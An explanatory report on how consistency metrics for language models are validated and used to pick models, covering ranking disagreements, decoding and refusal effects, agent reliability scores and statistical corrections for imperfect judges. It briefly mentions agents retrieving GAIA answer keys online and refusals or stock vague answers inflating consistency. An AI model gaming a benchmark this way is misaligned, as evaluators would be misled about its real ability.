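Even without human ratings, we can check whether different agreement functions rank models the same way. Raj and colleagues (2023) scored eight models on reworded questions from TruthfulQA. The table shows four of their consistency metrics, with each model's rank in brackets. For contradiction and entropy, a lower value means higher consistency.

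| Model | Paraphrase detector (%) | Entailment (%) | Contradiction (%) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 (1) | 35.5 (1) | 20.9 (1) | 1.4 (1) |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 (2) | 26.5 (2) | 33.6 (7) | 1.6 (3) |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 (3) | 24.9 (3) | 23.7 (2) | 1.5 (2) |
| OPT-6.7B | 24.4 (4) | 13.3 (6) | 29.6 (4) | 1.7 (joint 4) |
| OPT-1.3B | 22.4 (5) | 16.2 (4) | 33.2 (5) | 1.8 (6) |
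| Llama 2-13B | 20.7 (6) | 13.6 (5) | 34.1 (8) | 1.7 (joint 4) |
| OPT-125M | 4.1 (7) | 9.7 (7) | 33.5 (6) | 1.9 (joint 7) |
| OPT-350M | 2.1 (8) | 6.5 (8) | 27.0 (3) | 1.9 (joint 7) |

Of the eight models, Flan-T5 XL ranks second for consistency when scored by the paraphrase detector but seventh when scored by contradiction. The same change of score moves OPT-350M from last to third. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is only 0.33, compared with 0.93 between the paraphrase detector and entailment rankings.

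OPT-350M probably ranks well for avoiding contradiction because it is a weak model whose answers are often unrelated to each other, not because it is consistent. If 6.5% of its answer pairs agree and 27% conflict, about two-thirds do neither.

All four metrics rank text-davinci-003 first, but a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers couldn't have used it. It would have chosen Flan-T5 XL by two metrics and StableVicuna by the other two. Semantic entropy and entailment, which had the two highest correlations in the 2023 study, disagree about second place, so the disagreement remains even without contradiction's ranking. Ignoring that ranking would be reasonable, because contradiction correlated only weakly with people's labels in the 2022 study. The margins are small and the table gives no standard errors, so the disagreement between semantic entropy and entailment could be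 due to chance.

BERTScore gives models such similar scores that a small bias towards one model's style could change their order. In the 2022 table, the four OPT models score between 85.6% and 86.1% when they sample their answers, a range of half a percentage point. BERTScore ranks the smallest model, OPT-125M, first, whereas the paraphrase detector ranks the largest first.

Swapping one LLM judge for another may do less harm than switching to a different kind of metric. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, had a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, regrade the answers of 11 models. Changing the judge affected the scores more than it affected the ranking by calibrated accuracy. However, a ranking by recall was more sensitive to the choice of judge, and neither ranking measured consistency.

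### Decoding settings, length, refusals and stock answers

A consistency score also depends on factors that a fair comparison should hold constant, such as the decoding method, the rule by which a model picks its next token. Switching from always taking the most likely token to sampling lowered OPT-2.7B's score from 37.6% to 14.2%, and that of the smallest model, with about a twentieth as many parameters, from 27.7% to 6.2%. OPT-2.7B is more consistent under either method, but if only OPT-2.7B used sampling, the smaller model would appear about twice as consistent.

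Adjusting the scores afterwards wouldn't work, because decoding affects some models more than others. GPT-3's score fell only 8.2 points with sampling, from 62.2% to 54.0%.

It isn't always possible to give every model the same settings. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0 where they could, but developers of reasoning models don't let users choose it, so those models ran with default settings. They also warn that testing at a temperature of 0 may overstate reliability if a company would use a higher one to get better answers. It therefore seems best to test each model with the settings it would have in production.

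The score also depends partly on the service that runs the model. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, because the server processed requests in batches of varying size. Two companies that rent the same model from different providers could therefore measure different scores.

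Answer length is harder to hold constant because it is part of a model's style. It can also mislead people choosing a metric. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that many uncertainty measures depend on answer length, and so do many of the automatic correctness measures that researchers test them against. For example, ROUGE-L gives short answers higher scores. If an uncertainty measure and a correctness measure both score long answers worse, they will agree more than they should, and the uncertainty measure will look better than it is. Asking all the candidate models for answers in the same short format would reduce the problem, provided the company also wants short answers in production.

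Refusals can raise a score too. If one model gives the same refusal every time on 30% of prompts and has a pairwise agreement of 0.70 on the rest, its overall score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79. A second model that answers every prompt with an agreement of 0.75 scores lower, even though it is more consistent on the prompts that both answer. One remedy is to report refusals separately and compare the models on the prompts that both answered. The comparison should still include prompts that a model refuses on only some runs, because a user would notice that inconsistency.

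The extreme case is a model that gives the same answer to everything. Elazar and colleagues built a similar baseline, which was perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. No real candidate would be that bad, but any change that pushes a model towards safe, vague answers will also raise its consistency score.

### Raising consistency without accuracy

Raj and colleagues (2023) tested Ask-to-Choose, a method for making a model more consistent. The model first answers several rewordings of a question. It then receives new rewordings, each with its earlier answers as options, and picks the answer that seems most correct. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the answers with reference answers, using ROUGE-1 and BLEURT, a trained model.

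| Model | Consistency by paraphrase detector (%) | Accuracy by ROUGE-1 (%) | Accuracy by BLEURT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 → 88.9 | 42.1 → 41.0 | 43.9 → 45.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 → 77.5 | 27.9 → 28.1 | 38.0 → 40.7 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 → 15.6 | 40.1 → 44.2 | 43.1 → 63.4 |
| Llama 2-13B | 20.7 → 18.0 | 43.2 → 40.6 | 46.9 → 60.8 |

The first two models became far more consistent, but their accuracy barely changed. StableVicuna became less consistent and, by both measures, more accurate. The accuracy measures are crude, and for Llama 2 one improved while the other worsened, so the large gains on BLEURT may not be real. Still, there is no sign that the models that became more consistent also became much more accurate.

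Part of the gain in consistency may come from the list of options, which always includes "Don't know the correct answer". A model that chooses this option whenever it is unsure will be consistent but give the user no useful information. The published results don't show how often the models chose it.

The answers did agree more often, which may even be what a company wants, for instance when all its customers should hear the same warranty terms. But Flan-T5 XL's rise from 43.6% to 77.5% would put it above an unaided text-davinci-003, and a buyer who took consistency as a sign of quality would then prefer the less accurate model. A vendor could use the same technique to do well in a comparison. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

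### Picking the best of several candidates

The highest score in a comparison is usually too high, because picking the top score tends to favour a model whose measurement error was positive. If ten models are equally consistent and each score has a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.03, above the true value. With five models the excess is about 0.02, and with two it is about 0.01.

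These figures assume the errors are independent. If all the models answer the same prompts, some of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect their ranking, so the excess is smaller. Choosing the top scorer can still be worthwhile. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's expected lead over the average is about 0.04, and half of that is real. Testing the winner on new prompts would give an unbiased score.

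Random variation in an LLM judge adds to the uncertainty. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, GPT-4o mini graded the same 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, about the same as the typical gap between neighbouring models. *MÖVE* recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers, which seems right for consistency scores too.

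*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that rankings of AI agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. An agent may rank higher only because it does well on the kind of task that the test happened to include.

Models of similar quality are especially hard to separate by consistency. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) used an unusual measure of consistency, based on how regularly a model acting as a judge preferred the same competitor across many questions. Across all 24 judges, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Elo scores, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Among the strongest group, the correlation was only 0.12. That group was small, so the 0.12 is imprecise, but a company choosing among good models would be comparing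 models in that range.

### Pairwise accuracy in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have studied for much longer whether a metric picks the better of two systems. In the largest study, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems that Microsoft had evaluated. They argue that people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, so a metric should be judged by how often it chooses correctly:

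accuracy = (system pairs on which the metric and people prefer the same system) / (all system pairs)

COMET, a neural model trained on human ratings, was the best metric over 3,344 pairs, at 83.4%. BERTScore reached 78.3% and BLEU 74.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

Many of those pairs were nearly equal in quality, so even the human preference may have been wrong. On the 1,717 pairs for which people's ratings differed significantly, COMET matched the human preference 96.5% of the time and BLEU 88.2%. BLEU's ranking was the opposite of the human one on 203 of these pairs, and its margin was at least 1.3 points in half of them. Translation researchers have commonly treated a margin of one or two points as safe.

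Metrics were more trustworthy when their score differences were tested for significance. When Kocmi and colleagues counted only the pairs that passed such a test, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. However, the test missed some improvements. People saw a significant difference in 17.3% of the pairs whose COMET scores did not differ significantly.

Pairwise accuracy has a weakness of its own, because it gives full credit for a correct guess made with no confidence. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy:

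SPA = average over system pairs of 1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

Here pₕ is a p-value from the human ratings and pₘ is one from the metric. To calculate each, a program repeatedly shuffles the two systems' scores on the same sentences and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means strong evidence for the first system, a value near 1 means strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means no preference. If the human ratings clearly favour the first system (pₕ = 0.02) and the metric's scores barely do (pₘ = 0.45), the metric gets 1 under ordinary accuracy and 0.57 under the soft version. If the metric's scores slightly favour the second system instead (pₘ = 0.55), ordinary accuracy falls to 0, but the soft version only falls to 0.47.

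The soft version also distinguishes more finely between metrics. On one set of 14 translation systems, ordinary accuracy took only 11 different values across 21 metrics, while the soft version took a different value for each metric. Across six datasets, the soft version found 31% more significant differences between metrics on average, and the organisers of the main annual comparison of translation metrics adopted it in 2024. The soft version would be even more useful for consistency, where a study might include only five models. Five models make ten pairs, so ordinary accuracy could only change in steps of 0.1.

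To calculate either measure for a consistency metric, researchers would need people to rate many models' answers to the same prompts. No one seems to have done this.

### When a metric beats a small human study

Wei and Jia make the best argument for using a metric to choose between models. They note that human evaluation can also pick the wrong system by chance when the number of ratings is limited. They treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but much less noisy. A metric with a small bias can therefore identify the better system more often than a small group of raters can. In one case they describe, the first round of human ratings disagreed with most metrics about two translation systems, but a second round agreed with the metrics.

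They tested the idea on 1,324 pairs of translation systems. After removing the effects of noisy ratings and limited test sets, they estimated that BERTScore would score the wrong system higher in 8.6% of pairs. This made BERTScore about as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system. Detecting a gap of one point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 human ratings, even if raters always gave each sentence its correct average score.

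The same reasoning applies to the terse and wordy models, whose true rates are 0.80 and 0.85. If people label 100 independent answer pairs from each, the worse model will score higher by chance about 18% of the time. With 600 pairs from each, this falls to about 1%. A metric can easily score 10,000 pairs from each model. If it mislabels 5% of equivalent pairs and 5% of non-equivalent pairs from both models, it will almost always rank them correctly. But if it misses 20% of the wordy model's equivalent pairs instead of 5%, it will almost always rank the terse model higher.

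The metric has the advantage over a human study when the study is small and the models are close, but only if the metric's bias is nearly the same for both models. The bias is most likely to be similar for two versions of one model, or for one model given two different instructions, because the answers are likely to have a similar length and style. It is much less likely to be similar for models from different developers, which most buyers are choosing between.

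Bias also depends on the task. On summaries, Wei and Jia estimated that ROUGE would prefer the wrong system in 29% of pairs and BERTScore in 34%, even with unlimited data. They didn't test any consistency metrics, and nobody appears to have worked out how many human ratings a consistency metric is worth. Their estimates assume that people are unbiased on average, but adding more raters wouldn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

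### Agents whose outcomes can be checked

Some tasks don't require judging equivalence. For example, an AI agent, which uses tools to complete a task in several steps, either books the right flight or doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of such tasks. They used GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times.

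They define outcome consistency as

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Four successes out of five give 0.36, although six of the ten pairs of attempts have the same outcome, so this score isn't comparable with pairwise agreement.

The formula in an earlier version of the paper gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, four outside readers independently noticed the mistake. The team also found and blocked ways for agents to get the GAIA answers, including copies of the answer key online. An agent that looks up the answer every time would seem both accurate and consistent.

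An agent that consistently fails can still get a high consistency score. The tracker lists an agent that completed only 16.7% of the tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents. An agent that completed 50.3% had the lowest, at 0.55. This is partly because the formula's minimum score rises as an agent's success rate moves away from 50%. An agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts can't score below 0.81, while one that succeeds on half of them could score 0. Outcome consistency is therefore not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way.

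Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures of consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability, and safety. Together, these measures can distinguish agents with similar accuracy. For example, two agents on the tracker complete 80.0% and 79.0% of the tasks. The first agent's stated confidence barely predicts whether it has succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the second. The order of the first agent's steps also varies more from run to run, with a similarity of 0.63 compared with 0.78. A company that needs to check doubtful cases or audit the agent's work would have good reason to prefer the second.

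The 15 models became much more accurate over two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. A company therefore has to measure both capability and consistency, because the most capable model may not be the most consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require a minimum level of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to production. They say the level should depend on who, if anyone, checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable when it works without review. They regard meeting this minimum as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

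### Production decisions on record

There seems to be no published account of a company that chose a model by its consistency score and reported how the choice turned out. Wu and colleagues list the effect of imperfect consistency metrics on later tasks as an open question.

The nearest case to choosing a model by its consistency score is a recommendation by Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM. They ran five models on financial tasks such as answering questions about company filings and writing database queries, and counted two outputs as consistent only if the texts were identical. At a temperature of 0, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3-8B, were 100% consistent, while the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was 12.5% consistent. They sorted the models into three tiers, approved the small ones for all regulated tasks and labelled the largest non-compliant.

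This is weak evidence for such a firm rule. Each condition had only 16 runs, and 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. The study included only one model of 120 billion parameters, so it can't show that size was the cause. Identical text is also a stricter standard than the "consistent and traceable decision-making" required by the regulation it quotes. The study also defined a measure of whether the figures and citations in an answer changed, which is closer to what an auditor would care about, but the tiers are based on identical text, so a model could reach the top tier by always giving the same wrong answer.

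Microsoft's experience with BLEU is better documented, though BLEU measures translation quality, not consistency. Kocmi and colleagues report that the company's developers used it as their main automatic metric. If a new model improved on BLEU, people rated its translations before the company decided whether to deploy it. If its score fell, the developers usually rejected it without a human evaluation.

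The ratings suggest that Microsoft rejected some better models by relying on BLEU. When people compared its systems with those of other companies, BLEU matched their preference on 90.7% of pairs and COMET on 98.4%. When they compared successive versions of Microsoft's own systems, BLEU matched their preference on 99.4%, the highest of the 12 metrics tested. This increase probably doesn't mean that BLEU had become more accurate, because the developers had already discarded the models that people might have liked despite a lower BLEU score, and those disagreements could not appear in the data.

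Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, and they note that the surviving pairs may have been easy for every metric. But any company that uses a consistency score to draw up a shortlist, and asks people to rate only the models on it, will likewise have no human ratings of the models it rejected. It would need ratings of some of those models to find out whether the score is excluding ones that people would have preferred.

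## What evidence a production decision needs

Suppose an online retailer wants a language model to answer customers' questions about returns, deliveries and warranties. The two candidates are about equally accurate, but model B is wordier and costs more than model A. The retailer will pay for B only if it is more consistent. Published correlations between metrics and human ratings can't show whether it is, because they come from other models and other kinds of questions. The retailer needs people to rate answers from both candidates, even the one its metric ranks lower.

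### Designing the study

The retailer should start by writing down when two answers count as equivalent. For customer support, a sensible test is whether a customer who acted on either answer would take the same steps by the same deadline and get the same money or goods. "We'll refund your card" and "We'll send you a voucher" are then not equivalent, but a friendlier greeting makes no difference. The definition also has to cover awkward cases, such as when one answer explains the returns policy and the other passes the customer to a member of staff.

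Researchers often skip this step. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurements that social scientists had made by prompting language models. For 29 of them, the researchers had described the concept with only a word or a short phrase. The paper recommends having several people label some examples, discuss their disagreements and refine the definition. The retailer could do this with about 30 answer pairs and leave those pairs out of the results.

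The questions should come from real customers. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of them from such data. The retailer could instead draw 10,000 past questions at random from a full year, so that the Christmas rush is included. People may write differently to a chatbot than to staff, so questions from a short trial of the chatbot would be better still.

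Each model then answers every question twice, with the instructions, documents, settings and provider that the retailer would use in production. This follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The guide gives the example of a customer-facing application, which should be tested with prompts and a style of interaction that resemble real use.

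Asking each question twice gives one pair of answers per question, so the 10,000 pairs for each model are independent. This design tests whether a model answers consistently when a question is repeated. The retailer could also test rewording by phrasing the question differently the second time, but people would have to check that the meaning hadn't changed.

The metric scores all the pairs, and people rate 400 from each model. Both models get the same questions, so neither has an easier set. Raters see each question with its two answers in random order, without the model's name. They may still recognise B by its long answers, so hiding the name only partly prevents favouritism.

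Finally, the retailer should fix its decision rule before anyone sees the results. It might choose B only if the 95% confidence interval for B's lead, corrected for the metric's errors, lies entirely above 0, and otherwise choose A. Without such a rule, someone who prefers B could keep trying different metrics until B wins. The International Network recommends preregistration, or agreeing on the objectives and method before collecting data. It also warns against adjusting a test on the same data that produces the final results, so if the retailer tunes its judge's instructions or a cut-off, it should use separate pairs.

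### Kinds of validity evidence

A comparison with human ratings is only one of several kinds of evidence for the metric's validity. The table applies four of these to the retailer's study.

| Evidence | General question | What the retailer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measurement cover all the important parts of the concept? | Whether the questions cover all its support work, and whether the ratings cover amounts, deadlines, eligibility and next steps |
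| Convergent | Does it agree with an accepted measurement of the same thing? | Whether the metric agrees with people's ratings of the same pairs |
| Discriminant | Does it measure the concept and not something related to it? | Whether the metric notices when "30 days" becomes "14 days", and whether it penalises equivalent answers for differing in length |
| Predictive | Does it predict outcomes that it should be related to? | Whether customers contact the retailer again more often after asking questions that get inconsistent answers |

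In practice, researchers rely mostly on convergent evidence. Desai and colleagues found it for 39 of the 50 measurements (38 according to their chart). For eight measurements, researchers reported no validation, and for 28 of the other 42 they reported only one kind. Some comparisons were very small. In one case, people had labelled just 50 of 68,000 posts.

Convergent evidence can still reveal serious problems. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model score 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation. The scores for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability were almost identical across five runs, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, but their correlations with the same organisations' survey answers were only 0.03 to 0.18. The model may still have read the texts correctly,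 because it scored how prominent a concern was in a public document, while the survey asked how strong the concern was. There would be a similar mismatch if a metric scored similarity and the retailer's raters judged equivalence.

According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the most important kind of evidence depends on the claim. The retailer mainly needs convergent and discriminant evidence to claim that B's answers agree more often than A's. Claiming that B would lead to fewer complaints requires predictive evidence, which is harder to get. Complicated questions may produce both inconsistent answers and repeat contacts, so the two could be correlated even if inconsistency did no harm. The retailer could reduce this problem by comparing questions on the same topic or by trying both models on randomly chosen customers.

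### Inverting the error rates

Suppose the ratings show the same error rates as in the earlier example of a terse and a wordy model. The metric misses 5% of A's equivalent pairs and 20% of B's, and wrongly matches 5% of each model's different pairs, so its raw scores are 0.77 for A and 0.69 for B. With a as the miss rate and b as the false match rate, rearranging the earlier formula for the observed score gives the true rate:

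t = (observed score − b)/(1 − a − b)

This is (0.77 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.80 for A and (0.6875 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.85 for B, so B is more consistent.

This correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a task close to judging equivalence. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs from different reviewers' reports as similar or not. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, it missed 13% of the similar pairs and wrongly classified 3% of the others as similar. The correction assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

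The retailer must measure the error rates separately for each model. If it used the average miss rate of 12.5% for both, the corrected scores would be 0.87 for A and 0.77 for B. The order would be wrong, and the gap would be larger than in the raw scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure with real data. Two models answered biology questions, and using one set of error rates for both led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

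Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is 1 − a − b, for each model. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In the retailer's study, J is 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates, so a low J is a reason not to trust the corrected score.

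The choice of pairs for rating also affects the estimated error rates. In a random sample of 400 pairs from B, raters would judge only about 60 to be different, and the metric would wrongly match about three of those. With so few different pairs, the 95% interval for the metric's false match rate would run from about 2% to 14%.

A stratified sample gives more information. The retailer could rate 200 pairs that the metric classified as the same and 200 that it classified as different. It must then weight the results, because each rated pair stands for about 34 of B's 10,000 pairs in the first group and about 16 in the second. Without weights, the miss rate would seem to be about 36% instead of 20%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten pairs with each human label, then using the estimated error rates to decide how many more of each to rate. Weighting also works if the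 retailer samples by topic, for example to get extra ratings of rare but expensive warranty disputes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the metric's average directly, without estimating error rates. It also works for graded scores. The corrected score is

mean metric score over all pairs + mean of (human − metric) over the rated pairs

Suppose a graded metric gives A's 10,000 pairs an average of 0.72. On the 400 pairs that people rated, the human average is 0.81 and the metric's is 0.74. The metric is 0.07 too low on average, so the corrected score is 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79.

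This score is more precise than the human average alone. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.40 for the human ratings, 0.30 for the metric's scores and 0.25 for the difference between them. With independent pairs, the standard error from ratings alone is 0.40/√400 = 0.020. For the corrected score, it is approximately

√(0.30²/10,000 + 0.25²/400) = 0.013

The 95% interval is then about 0.76 to 0.82. Without the metric, people would have to rate about 970 pairs to get the same precision. The metric helps because it follows the human ratings closely enough that the differences between the two vary less than the ratings themselves. If the standard deviation of the differences were 0.40 or more, the metric would not help.

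Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples and yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than inverting the error rates. They assume that the rated pairs are a random subset, so a stratified sample needs weights here too. They also describe a version that gives the metric less weight when it is less informative.

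The next table gives approximate standard errors for the retailer's yes-or-no metric, with 400 randomly chosen pairs rated for each model.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Inverting the error rates | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.011 | 0.015 |

For B, inverting the error rates gives a less precise estimate than the 400 human ratings alone. Only the weighted version is more precise than the ratings alone for both models. If B's true lead is five percentage points, the weighted version would give the retailer about a 78% chance of an interval above 0, compared with 46% for the ratings alone. A calculation that pairs the models' results on each question might raise that chance further.

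Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run significance tests on an LLM judge's raw scores. In one demonstration, a real judge had "substantial agreement" with people, but its scores still showed a highly significant difference where none existed. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge is precise, even a slight bias towards one model can produce a significant result.

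By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the retailer's study, the squared correlation is 0.73 for A and 0.33 for B, so the metric is clearly useful for A and borderline for B.

### What to report

The retailer should report the corrected scores with their intervals, and the two error rates for each model. Published work often omits intervals, and only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The report should also give the agreement between raters, separately for pairs labelled the same and pairs labelled different.

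The share of identical pairs matters too. Suppose that 40% of A's pairs contain two identical answers. The metric will get all of those right, so its misses all fall among the other equivalent pairs, which also make up 40% of the total. Its miss rate is therefore 5% across all equivalent pairs but 10% on those with different wording. The retailer can count identical pairs automatically and have its raters judge only the rest.

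The International Network also recommends recording the model version, provider, settings and exact code, and keeping the logs of both the model and the judge. Its main advice on automated scoring is to validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. It mentions prediction-powered inference and inter-rater agreement as options, but doesn't say how many ratings to collect or how much agreement is enough.

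Other official guidance is still developing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST announced a draft guide that is partly for companies deploying AI and is meant to inform procurement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) replied that accuracy isn't enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. In August, NIST published the first draft of a separate document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. This method suits the retailer's problem better than a general benchmark would.

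The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But the code applies to companies that develop models, not to their customers.

### When to repeat the check

Akgul advises rechecking metrics in new domains and after major model updates. This advice would apply if the retailer started selling insurance or moved to a new version of B. A new version might write shorter answers, which could change the metric's miss rate. The retailer should also repeat the check if it changes the metric, for example by updating an LLM judge.

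Keeping the rated pairs reduces the need for new ratings. If the metric gives the old pairs the same scores as before, the metric hasn't changed, and the retailer needs new ratings only for the new answers. If the scores have changed, the retailer can use the old ratings to measure the metric's new error rates before it examines the model.

A change in customers' questions affects the two corrections differently. Suppose the retailer gets more open-ended questions, and the share of A's pairs that are equivalent falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the metric still misses 5% of equivalent pairs and wrongly matches 5% of different ones, inverting the old error rates still gives the correct share. Prediction-powered inference would add the old average difference of 0.03 to the metric's average, which is already correct, and give 0.53. Lee and colleagues prefer inverting the error rates for this reason.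 The advantage disappears if the new questions also make answers harder to compare.

For monitoring between checks, Akgul suggests logging several answers at each decision and tracking consistency alongside measures such as response time and user satisfaction. A system could discard inconsistent answers automatically or pass them to a person. The retailer would need to generate extra answers to live questions, perhaps only for a sample of them. Akgul cautions against using consistency alone to judge trust when the stakes are high.

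### Whether ratings cost too much

Human ratings may be affordable even for a small company. Wu and colleagues paid people $1 to rate five pairs, which took a median of 5 minutes and 13 seconds. At 20 cents per rating, the full set of 14,880 ratings cost about $3,000 before the platform's fees. At the same price, five ratings for each of the retailer's 800 pairs would cost $800.

The retailer's own staff would cost more, but they know the returns policy and are less likely to miss a difference that matters. If three of them rated every pair at two minutes each, the work would take 80 hours.

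It could save money by having one person rate most pairs and a second person rate perhaps 100 of them to measure agreement. A fixed number of ratings gives a more precise average when spread over more pairs, but other raters would no longer outvote an individual's mistakes. If a rater mislabels 5% of pairs of each kind, B's lead of five points would look like 4.5, which is tolerable. Mistakes would be a bigger problem if raters made more of them on B's long answers.

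Dropping the metric wouldn't save money, because people would have to rate about 1,900 pairs instead of 800 to match the weighted method's precision.

A smaller study can still detect large differences between models. With 100 rated pairs per model, costing $200 at five ratings each, the retailer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a lead of ten percentage points, but less than a 30% chance with a lead of five. Arawjo demonstrates corrections with as few as 25 human labels and sets a minimum of 15. With so few labels, a study could identify a very poor metric but probably couldn't tell two good models apart.

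Some checks don't need raters. The retailer could take 50 real answers, change one important fact in each, such as a deadline or a refund amount, and use the metric to compare each original with its altered version. If the metric classed ten of the 50 pairs as equivalent, its false match rate on such changes would probably be between 11% and 33%. The retailer could then reject the metric before paying for any ratings.
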